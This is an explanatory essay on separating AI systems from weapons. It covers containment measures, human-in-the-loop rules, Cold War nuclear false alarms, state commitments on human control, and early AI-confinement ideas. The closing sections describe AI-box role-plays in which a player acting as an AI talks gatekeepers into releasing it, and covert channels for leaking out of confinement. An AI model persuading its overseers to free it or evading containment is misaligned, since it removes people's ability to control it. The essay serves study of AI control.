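# Keeping AI systems away from weapons: containment, physical isolation and influence over people

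## What it means to separate an AI system from weapons

Governments and AI developers use both technical measures and rules to keep AI systems from controlling weapons. A technical measure might be leaving out the network connection between a computer and a missile battery. The rules may specify who must approve an attack, or they may be clauses in a contract between a company and an army. The worry is greatest about nuclear command and control, which includes the sensors, communications, procedures and people involved in detecting a nuclear attack and in giving and carrying out launch orders. All five nuclear powers under the Nonproliferation Treaty have affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

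There is less agreement about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States does not support a ban, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit these weapons. AI also already assists with the steps that lead up to firing a weapon. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Their tasks include identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Because AI is already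 so involved in military work, it matters a great deal what actions a given system can start and who must approve them first.

### Models, agents and access

A model is a program that turns an input into an output using patterns it has learned from data. The best-known kind, the large language model, takes in text and often images, and produces text. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers and does nothing until a computer runs it. Its output then goes only where the surrounding software sends it, such as to a screen, a file or another program, so a model connected only to a screen cannot move a rudder.

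Tool access is permission for a model to act through software, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and what to do with it. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model as new text. An agent is a model that repeats this process, choosing each step based on the last result. The ordinary program controls which tools the model can use, so an administrator can add or remove a tool without retraining the model.

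Direct access is the ability to operate a weapon or machine by sending it commands, without needing a person to agree. Influence means changing what a person believes or does, with any physical act still carried out by that person. Both can lead to the same physical harm, but a barrier that stops commands does not stop advice. Researchers have had to run experiments to measure how strongly models can sway people.

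### One model in four configurations

Suppose a defence ministry acquires one model and installs it four times, keeping the weights identical and changing only the surroundings.

In configuration (a), an analyst types questions, for example about a rival's air defences, and reads the model's answers. The answers may be right, wrong or misleading, and they may supply knowledge that the analyst could not easily have found. Researchers call this last effect uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. The model can affect the outside world only through what the analyst does after reading the answers.

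In (b) the analyst's copy also has web and code tools, so it can send a message, alter a file or run a program on another machine before anyone reads its output. Nobody has given it a weapon, but whether it could reach one depends on what else is on the network, which the analyst probably does not know.

In (c), the model ranks possible targets for an officer. This is decision support, meaning software that sorts information or suggests options for a person who decides. The system sends out no commands, but its ranking determines what the officer looks at first. The officer may never look at a building that the model leaves off the list, or at an omitted warning sign that would have ruled out a target.

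In (d), the model has direct access to the weapon because its output goes to the weapon as commands, which the weapon carries out. The cable alone would not give it direct access. If the weapon waited for an officer to approve each target, the arrangement would be a faster version of (c).

| Configuration | What the model can cause | Who else must act | How fast | Can anyone stop the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
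| (a) Answers an analyst's questions | A change in what the analyst knows or believes | The analyst, then whoever acts on the analyst's work | At the pace of human reading and decision | Yes, until someone acts on the answer |
| (b) Also has web and code tools | Changes on any computer or account within its reach; messages to other people | Nobody, for effects in software; a person or a connected machine, for physical ones | Seconds to minutes | In part: an administrator can cut off the tools but cannot recall data already sent |
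| (c) Ranks targets for an officer | A change in which targets the officer considers, and in what order | The officer who selects the target, and whoever fires | As fast as the officer approves | Yes, until the weapon fires; afterwards only if the weapon allows recall |
| (d) Sends commands to a weapon | An attack | Nobody, once the weapon is active | At machine speed | Only if someone is watching, has the means to intervene and reacts in time |

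The copy that ranks targets is much closer to the weapon than the copy with web and code tools, but only the second can act without anyone's consent. Danger therefore does not increase steadily from one row to the next, and a safeguard designed for one of these copies may be nearly useless for the other.

### Three ways to contain a system

Containment is any measure that restricts what an AI system can affect, whatever the system's goals are. The older literature usually defines it more narrowly. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, count only measures that stop an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the power to dominate the world. Their paper concerns machines far more capable than people, but its logic also applies to modest systems. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that shows which failures must coincide for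 an accident to happen. The catastrophe requires six conditions, joined by AND gates. Three concern the AI's creation and power, including the failure of containment. The other three concern its goals: people fail to make them safe, the AI does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it. Because all six are required, containment that holds is enough to prevent the catastrophe even if every attempt to give the machine good goals has failed. A barrier between a model and a missile helps just as much when the model has no bad goal but misreads a radar image.

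One way to contain an AI system is to leave out a dangerous ability. A developer might keep material on weapon design out of the training data, or never train the model on the command format of a particular launcher. The omission then carries over to every copy of the model, and no one has to enforce it. But abilities are rarely separable. The ability to identify vehicles in satellite images, for example, is useful for both flood relief and targeting. A model with web access may also look up what its training left out. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a similar approach but weaker in principle, because the model still has the ability.

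Limiting what the system is connected to leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Physical isolation, or an air gap, means no network connection between two systems. The US government's definition, in the *Glossary Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, requires that the two have no physical connection and that data cross only by hand, under human control. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a trade-press definition, adds that wireless links count as connections too. Under the official definition, a person can still move data across the gap by carrying files on a memory stick, or by reading one screen and typing into another. An air gap around the target-ranking model therefore prevents it from commanding a weapon over the network but does not reduce its influence over the officer.

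A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *unidirectional gateway*, describes the hardware as physically unable to send anything back to the source network. This is a firmer guarantee than a software setting, which an intruder or an administrator might change. The effect of a diode depends on its direction. If it runs from the sensors to the target-ranking model, the model receives fresh radar data but can return nothing along that line. If it runs from the model to the weapon, it still carries commands to the weapon but blocks the reports that come back.

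The remaining way to separate an AI system from weapons is to require a person's approval before its output has any effect. The model may draft the email, write the code or propose the target, but the surrounding software holds the result until someone approves it. Unlike an air gap, this keeps most of the system's usefulness, which is why institutions like it. Its strength depends on what the person knows, how long they have to decide, whether they feel free to say no, and what happens when they cannot be reached. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires that armed drones and other unmanned platforms whose operators choose the targets be designed not to pick new targets when communications fail.

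None of these measures is good in itself. Barrett and Baum point to an argument that connecting an AI to the world could make it safer in some circumstances. They also say that confinement, their word for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, does not necessarily increase safety.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of consent refer to a loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a weapon can engage only targets that a person has selected and authorised. With a human on the loop, a person can stop an automated action but need not approve it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no approval and nobody can intervene. The image of the loop is older than the debate about AI weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop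 and those without.

The 2012 US directive is the usual point of reference for weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator", while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The autonomous class includes human-supervised weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive never uses the words "in the loop", but the Congressional Research Service matches the popular terms to its categories: the human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop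 for human-supervised ones and out of the loop for fully autonomous ones. A 2023 revision barely changed the central definition. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it replaced "human operator" with "operator", which the 2012 glossary had already defined as a person.

Under the directive, the model that ranks targets is part of a human-in-the-loop arrangement. Machines may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and even time the shot, provided that a person decides which ones to engage. The arrangement for the model that commands a weapon is human-on-the-loop if someone supervises it and human-out-of-the-loop if no one does. The directive does not cover the copy with web and code tools, because it excludes cyberspace systems.

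A person can also be in the loop without being able to stop the weapon. A "fire and forget" homing missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if nobody can call it back. By contrast, a person does not always choose the targets of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a person normally controls it directly, but the operator switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. The gun then chooses its own targets, and the human judgment lies in the decision to switch modes.

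Several writers would now drop the loop terms. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that the label depends on where one draws the loop. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. The terms also set no standard for how much a person must understand or contribute. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, objects that they suggest constant supervision, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. He stresses that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop, though a separate policy does for nuclear weapons.

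The two want different replacements. DiNapoli would make "meaningful human control" the standard for targeting, but Horowitz rejects that phrase because many precision-guided weapons already in service could not meet it. The official wording may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The loop terms still work if whoever uses them states the loop's boundary, which for weapons is most naturally selecting and engaging a particular target.

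### Why people withhold direct access

There are four recurring reasons for not letting a model take the last step, from ranking targets to commanding the weapon. The most obvious is that errors at this step are irreversible. An analyst can correct a bad answer and an administrator can often restore a damaged file, but nobody can undo a strike. People also fire on the wrong target, but requiring a second party's agreement gives someone one more chance to notice the mistake.

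Speed makes that chance smaller. It is also the best argument for automation, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to decide on each one separately. The 2012 directive therefore exempted human-supervised weapons from an extra round of senior review when they defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks, though not when they select people as targets. Outside that narrow case, the same speed means that a mistaken engagement may be over before a supervisor has understood it. Between two armed forces, fighting could escalate faster than either command can follow. KJZZ reports that rapid escalation is among the risks researchers and international organisations have long cited in their objections.

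Copies of one model also share the same faults. Given the same ambiguous radar picture and the same instructions, a hundred copies will tend to make the same mistake, so using more copies as a cross-check adds little protection. Human officers provide some protection because they will disagree about what the picture shows, and some will be slow to respond.

Responsibility also becomes unclear when no person chose the target. Those who might be responsible include the commander who activated the weapon, the officials who approved it and the company that trained the model, and each can blame the others. Horowitz replies that a human commander always authorises the use of force and answers for it. That is convincing for a Phalanx on a ship at sea, where the captain knows fairly well what the gun will shoot at. But by his own rule of thumb, autonomy is easier to reconcile with accountability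 when the battlefield is "cleaner", and a commander who puts a general-purpose model in charge of a weapon in a crowded city would be answering for choices that nobody could have described beforehand.

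## Computers and the decision to launch nuclear weapons, 1979 to 2024

In every nuclear-armed state whose arrangements are known, a national leader or a small group of leaders decides whether to launch. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody has seriously proposed handing that decision to a computer. But computers have done much of the work leading up to it since the 1950s, and several times they have reported attacks that were not happening. Those false alarms are the closest thing we have to a test of keeping a human in the loop when the decision is whether to launch nuclear weapons.

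### From warning to launch order

The American launch chain is the best documented, although the Pentagon keeps many details secret. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, follows it through an imagined Russian first strike. The chain starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust and large ground radars that track the missile. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, American planners want the warning to come from two independent kinds of sensor, because a single fault is unlikely to affect both.

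Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, then assess how confident they are that the attack is real. If the signals persist, duty officers at the main command centres hold a threat assessment conference by secure telephone. If the evidence becomes stronger, a missile attack conference follows, in which the country's leaders discuss how to respond.

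Only the president can order a launch. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit", then chooses among prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command send that choice as a short encrypted message by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. The crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must each confirm and act to launch. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot disable an intercontinental missile once it has left its silo.

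All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles from a nearby submarine.

By 1979 software already did much of the work at the start of this chain. Early-warning radars filtered their returns automatically, and the satellites of the 1970s used automatic pattern recognition to separate missile plumes from background heat. In 1972 NORAD began networking its warning systems through computers at its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Those computers generated messages that went to officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. But from the president's decision onwards, a person had to act at every step.

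### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

There had been false warnings before. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since that radar system came into service, and that NORAD's commander had judged each time that there was no attack.

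The false alarm of 9 November 1979 appeared at four command centres at once and looked like an all-out attack on American command posts, bombers and missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. The National Security Archive reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data was transmitted for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles within six minutes, which may be an earlier point in the same sequence.

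According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers somehow got into the live warning display. The Archive says newspapers distorted this when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

The false warnings of June 1980 came from a fault in the equipment that relayed messages from NORAD's computers to other command centres. These messages normally reported that "000" missiles had been launched. On 3 June some of the zeros became 2s, and the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Within two minutes Strategic Air Command had alerted its bomber crews and told them to start their engines. Harold Brown (1980), the defence secretary, explained to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that neither the sensors nor NORAD's main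 computer had registered an attack. Officers recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes. The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system to find the cause. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers dealt with it this time without a threat assessment conference, although some crews again started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but engineers could not make it fail again in tests.

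The best-known story from these months is hard to date. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The White House memo supports Kimball's date because it mentions a conference early that morning. However, Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November. He may have combined two incidents.

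In September 1983 a Soviet warning system malfunctioned and indicated that American missiles were on their way. The night duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted it. If he had passed the warning on, other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes further than the evidence when it credits him alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. But they would have been deciding in a tense year. An American intelligence review, declassified in 2015, concluded that Soviet leaders really believed the United States wanted the kind of superiority that would allow a first strike.

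### How far the alarms vindicate human judgement

Brown told Carter to expect further false alerts but assured him that human safeguards left "no chance" of any irretrievable action. The details only partly support that assurance.

In the American cases, officers could check the alarm against the satellites in 1979, and against all the sensors and NORAD's main computer in 1980. An officer with a single screen and no second source could only have guessed. But the check may not have needed a person. The Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip for the June 1980 alarm, and a fairly simple program that compared each outgoing message with the main computer's data would probably have caught the error.

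Software would have had more trouble recognizing the 1979 alarm as false. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise produces the same data as a real attack. Someone had to look outside the data to see that the alarm was false. This argument is persuasive if the test data had replaced every sensor feed. But the satellites failed to confirm the attack, so at least one source seems to have been free of test data, and a program connected directly to that source could have reported the discrepancy. The lesson is then as much about where a system gets its data as about whether a person or a machine reads it.

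Petrov's decision came closest to resting on judgement alone, because he distrusted the system he was there to operate. But it was one officer's decision on one night, and is little evidence of what his colleagues would have done.

The good record also proves little, because eleven alarms are too few to show that the danger was close to zero. The seven alarms up to 1978, the one in November 1979 and the three in May and June 1980 all ended safely. If each had carried an independent one in five chance of ending in a launch, which is higher than anyone believes, all eleven would still have ended safely about 9 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 11).

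The alarms also came at fairly lucky moments. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, points out that officials might have been jumpier if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been worse. Such a coincidence was possible, since Brown put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them, but *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference in March 1980, when one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Sagan also thinks that officials learned too little because they blamed chips and tapes for organisational failures. Marshal Shulman, then a State Department adviser, complained of complacency.

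A false alarm may also alarm the other side if it sees forces preparing to respond. After the November alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for take-off and respond in kind. An unnamed official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

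### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried that an American strike could kill its leaders and cut communications, leaving nobody to order retaliation. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers developed Perimeter, a reserve system for that case. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. It would activate under set conditions, such as a loss of contact with political and military leaders and signs of nuclear explosions. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

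The dispute is about how much Perimeter did by itself. Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version, nicknamed the Dead Hand, which would have launched the surviving missiles if it could not reach the leadership. The Soviet Union seems to have rejected this in favour of a version that automatically passed launch authority down to officers but always needed a person to act. This account and the National Security Archive's both draw on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. Russian media say that it still exists and uses some form of AI, while the National Security Archive could say only that it may have been operational into the early 1990s and that Russia would have to declassify documents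 to settle the question.

Even on the cautious account, the bunker crew provided only a limited human check on a launch. The system's conditions determined when they received authority, and with communications gone they would have had few ways to check whether Moscow had been destroyed. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy that the system left launch orders to so few people with so much automation.

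### The case against delegating a launch

Geist and Lohn's report is based on three workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held in May and June 2017. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including nuclear-security specialists, AI researchers and officials, who considered the years up to 2040. They thought AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability but disagreed about how. Their conclusions are expert opinion rather than experimental results. The discussions predate today's language models, but most of the arguments apply to any kind of software.

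Real nuclear attacks are so rare that practically every warning is false, even with good sensors. A machine programmed to retaliate whenever its warning display showed a massive attack would have launched in November 1979. Its designers could require stronger confirmation, but every extra condition makes the machine more likely to fail at its purpose, which is to retaliate against a real attack.

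No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so there are no real examples to train an AI system on. War games and simulations can fill some of the gap. Geist and Lohn fairly add that people have no experience of nuclear war either. Lin would answer that people can sometimes guess at things they do not know, and that fear of nuclear war, wisdom and mercy belong in the decision.

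In most tasks that software does well, such as planning a route, no one is trying to make it fail, but a nuclear enemy would try. Geist and Lohn describe three general methods: breaking into the computers, corrupting the training data, and manipulating what the sensors detect. An enemy who believed it had found a pattern of launches that the system would classify as harmless might be tempted to strike first. Deception can occasionally reduce tension, because a country confident that it can fool the other side's missile-tracking software has less reason to fear for its own missiles. But this does not help a country that has let software decide whether to launch.

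The threat of certain, automatic retaliation is good at deterring a surprise attack, but Geist and Lohn call the same arrangement a recipe for disaster in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces around to send signals. The eight minutes that NORAD took in 1979 were already longer than the three to seven minutes that Brzezinski believed the president would have to order retaliation. Governments face this time pressure because they have missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground and plan to launch them before that happens, not because of computers. Blair thought that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launching under attack became part of war planning. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning.

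These arguments are strong against automatic launch, which hardly anyone defends. Workshop participants disagreed about using computers as advisers. Some wanted decisions about nuclear war kept under strictly human control, and others thought this unrealistic. Younger participants seemed more comfortable relying on a computer. Geist and Lohn expected that once an AI system beat people at parts of military war games, commanders would treat its suggestions as equal to or better than a human adviser's, perhaps without good reason. But they also thought that a proven AI adviser could reduce human error, and that the most dangerous period would come just after a new capability arrived.

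### Limited roles, and how far they stay limited

The case for using AI elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise starts with the computers already in use there. Lin gives the example of predictive maintenance, in which software works out which parts of a missile or aircraft to replace before they fail. A mistake wastes a spare part or causes some downtime. He also suggests using AI to recognise people at the entrances to nuclear sites, and to help monitor whether staff with access to the weapons remain reliable, which would strengthen human control.

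Hays also sees a use for AI in communications, where software could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than operators can. In early warning, software might help distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. Better warning data could give leaders more time to confer. This is probably the best argument for using AI anywhere near the launch decision, because lack of time makes false alarms so dangerous. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that people would keep the authority.

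Lin offers six conditions that make a use less risky: mistakes do little harm, industry is doing something similar, people have time to review the output, the output can be tested against a clear right answer, the rest of the system works without the new component, and an independent safeguard can limit the damage if it fails. Maintenance meets nearly all of them. Missile warning does badly because mistakes could be catastrophic, there may be only minutes for review, and nobody has sensor data from a real nuclear attack to test against. The system could still work without the new component, though, if officers kept the old displays and went on using them. Rerouting messages falls in between, because an operator can test whether a message arrived, but a fault in wartime might stop a genuine order or an order to cease fire.

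In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, sees clear value in AI for warhead design and safety but worries about errors that pass from one system to the next. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. A small mistake by a model that labels satellite images might reach an intelligence summary, then a warning assessment, and finally a briefing for the president, with each stage appearing to confirm the last. That would remove the protection that independent sources gave in 1979 and 1980.

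People under stress also tend to trust machines too much, a tendency called automation bias. Shanahan thinks the danger is worse when leaders do not know that AI contributed to what they are reading. He would at least require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options.

Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, in which he described opportunities for adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton may have meant supporting functions, but then reconciling the two statements depends on the distinction between a supporting function and the command system itself, which neither man defines.

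### What governments had promised by the end of 2024

Several nuclear powers promised in these years to keep people in control of nuclear use, but their promises covered different things. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to the conference reviewing the Nonproliferation Treaty. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The words "informing" and "executing" extend the promise beyond the decision itself to the assessment of a warning and the work of the crews. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes, so it should apply to any kind of automation. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review made a similar commitment in October 2022, adding the phrase "in the loop" and covering decisions to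 end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is one step in the chain. The Chinese account, quoted by Lin, adds the words "instead of AI". The statement was presumably easier to agree on because it was brief and general. It also included China, which had no part in the 2022 paper.

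In section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, naming the working of weapons systems, the validation of messages from commanders, and "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision. These safeguards apply around and after the decision, and the passage does not expressly cover the warnings or advice that reach the president beforehand. A lawyer might argue that "weapons systems" includes them, since Hays mentions that the Air Force has designated the whole nuclear command network as a weapons system, but that reading would be strained.

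| Text | Actions that inform the decision | The decision itself | Actions that carry it out | Does it mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French working paper, August 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | No |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | No | Yes | No | In the Chinese wording |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Not expressly | Assumes that the president decides | Yes | Yes |

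Lin describes an arrangement in which software analyzes satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the national leader a confident recommendation, with no person involved until then. The leader decides, but has no other information. This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement. It would also satisfy section 1638, on its natural reading, provided that people carried out the order. The arrangement is much harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, unless the three governments claimed that assessing a missile warning is not "critical" to informing the decision. Lin thinks it is unclear whether promises to keep a human in the loop cover early warning.

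A 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI adopted the broader wording in a document that the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed. The State Department had earlier put the same language into a draft of its own declaration on responsible military AI, but removed it before publication, along with every reference to nuclear weapons. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition.

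Lin doubts that states could turn any of these promises into a verifiable agreement. Satellites can photograph submarines and missile silos under construction, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without examining the code it actually runs. A government that wanted to cheat could also disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that each nuclear power will have to rely mainly on restraint in how it uses AI in its own forces.

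## Early proposals for confining AI systems, 2002 to 2021

While governments decided which jobs to give computers in nuclear forces, a small group of writers asked whether anyone could confine a much more capable machine. Most had in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the cleverest people. Nobody had such a machine to test, so they used role-plays, design proposals and, in one case, a mathematical proof. They also drew on an older problem in computer security.

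### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, when the program's owner might use it to secretly collect that data. A customer can show a wrong answer as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted a way to confine any program, even one designed to leak, and accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement.

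The simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even an operating system's routine services can carry information out. He sorted the possible channels into storage that other programs can read, legitimate outputs such as the customer's bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. Designers could block each channel once they found it, but he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking the covert channels might also require deliberately slowing the program down. A customer who could tolerate a small leak might prefer only to limit how much information got out.

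Later writers on AI ran into the same difficulties. But Lampson's rules deliberately let the program send anything to the customer who called it, since the customer wants the result. With a highly capable AI, this channel causes the most concern, because a person reads the output and may act on it.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, tried to show that a person guarding a confined AI might be a weak safeguard. People kept suggesting to him that researchers could keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with only a text link to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. He replied that a superhuman AI would persuade the programmers to let it out. When people said nothing could persuade them to do that, he offered to play the AI in a private chat, with the doubter as "gatekeeper".

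Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He offered to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in the box, but both let him out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards, though he says he had followed its rules for the AI player in both games.

Under that protocol, the AI player may say anything within the story but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and willingly, so a release obtained by trickery does not count. Gatekeepers may resist by any means, including refusing outright or dropping out of character, as long as they keep talking until the time is up. They may not stall by making impossible demands. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one,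 and the cure works within the game. Neither player may reveal afterwards what happened unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He thought these opponents were curious rather than convinced that they could resist. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. According to the online forum LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all. The pseudonymous Tuxedage found the rules lacking and changed them in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, so those results are not comparable with the earlier ones. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three.

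If the players reported honestly, a man typing messages persuaded at least two people who could not imagine being persuaded. That is enough to refute the claim that a determined gatekeeper can never fail, but it is hard to conclude much more from the results, which Yudkowsky himself calls "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read the winning argument and insist that it would have failed on them. That is sensible in a bet, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the gatekeepers gave way to something a real AI could use or to something peculiar to the game. The players also chose one another, and a game in which the gatekeeper refuses for two hours is less likely to be written up than one that leads to a post like *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

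Money may have mattered too. The gatekeeper who lost the first of the high-stakes games wrote that he had planned to ignore the stakes because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. The results are consistent with this, since Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums and only one of the three played for large sums, but five games are very few. If the stakes had made no difference and his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, there would still have been a 30% chance that they included both small-stakes games.

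The games may also understate the danger. A human played the AI, and a real AI might be more persuasive. A gatekeeper in a real laboratory might also face real temptations, such as a working cure for a disease. Containment also has to work every time. If each conversation carried an independent 1 per cent chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be about 63 per cent (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100).

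The protocol's biggest gap for weapons is in its assumptions. It gives one gatekeeper sole power and authority to release the AI, while American launch crews work in pairs. Yudkowsky suggested games against a committee but left them for others to run. When an officer approves targets proposed by a model, the risk is one more routine approval, which the officer might give without suspecting anything. The officer would never face a request for freedom, and the game excludes unwitting consent. Later experiments measuring how far current models change people's minds are much better evidence than the games.

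### Oracles

If conversation with an AI is dangerous, one response is to allow no contact at all. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this in his 2010 essay *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, imagining an AI developed inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He objected that such a system would be pointless, because to be useful it must affect people in some way, and even letting them observe it would be a leak.

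The objection is right about total isolation but is weaker when the aim is to protect one particular thing. A ministry that doesn't connect a model to its missile launchers can still use the model for weather forecasts or maintenance schedules. It gives up only the benefits of letting the model operate the launchers.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a compromise called an oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A model that answers an analyst's questions and has no tools is roughly an oracle, though far less capable than the machines they had in mind. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, they considered physical barriers, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, and human weaknesses that an oracle could exploit through its answers.

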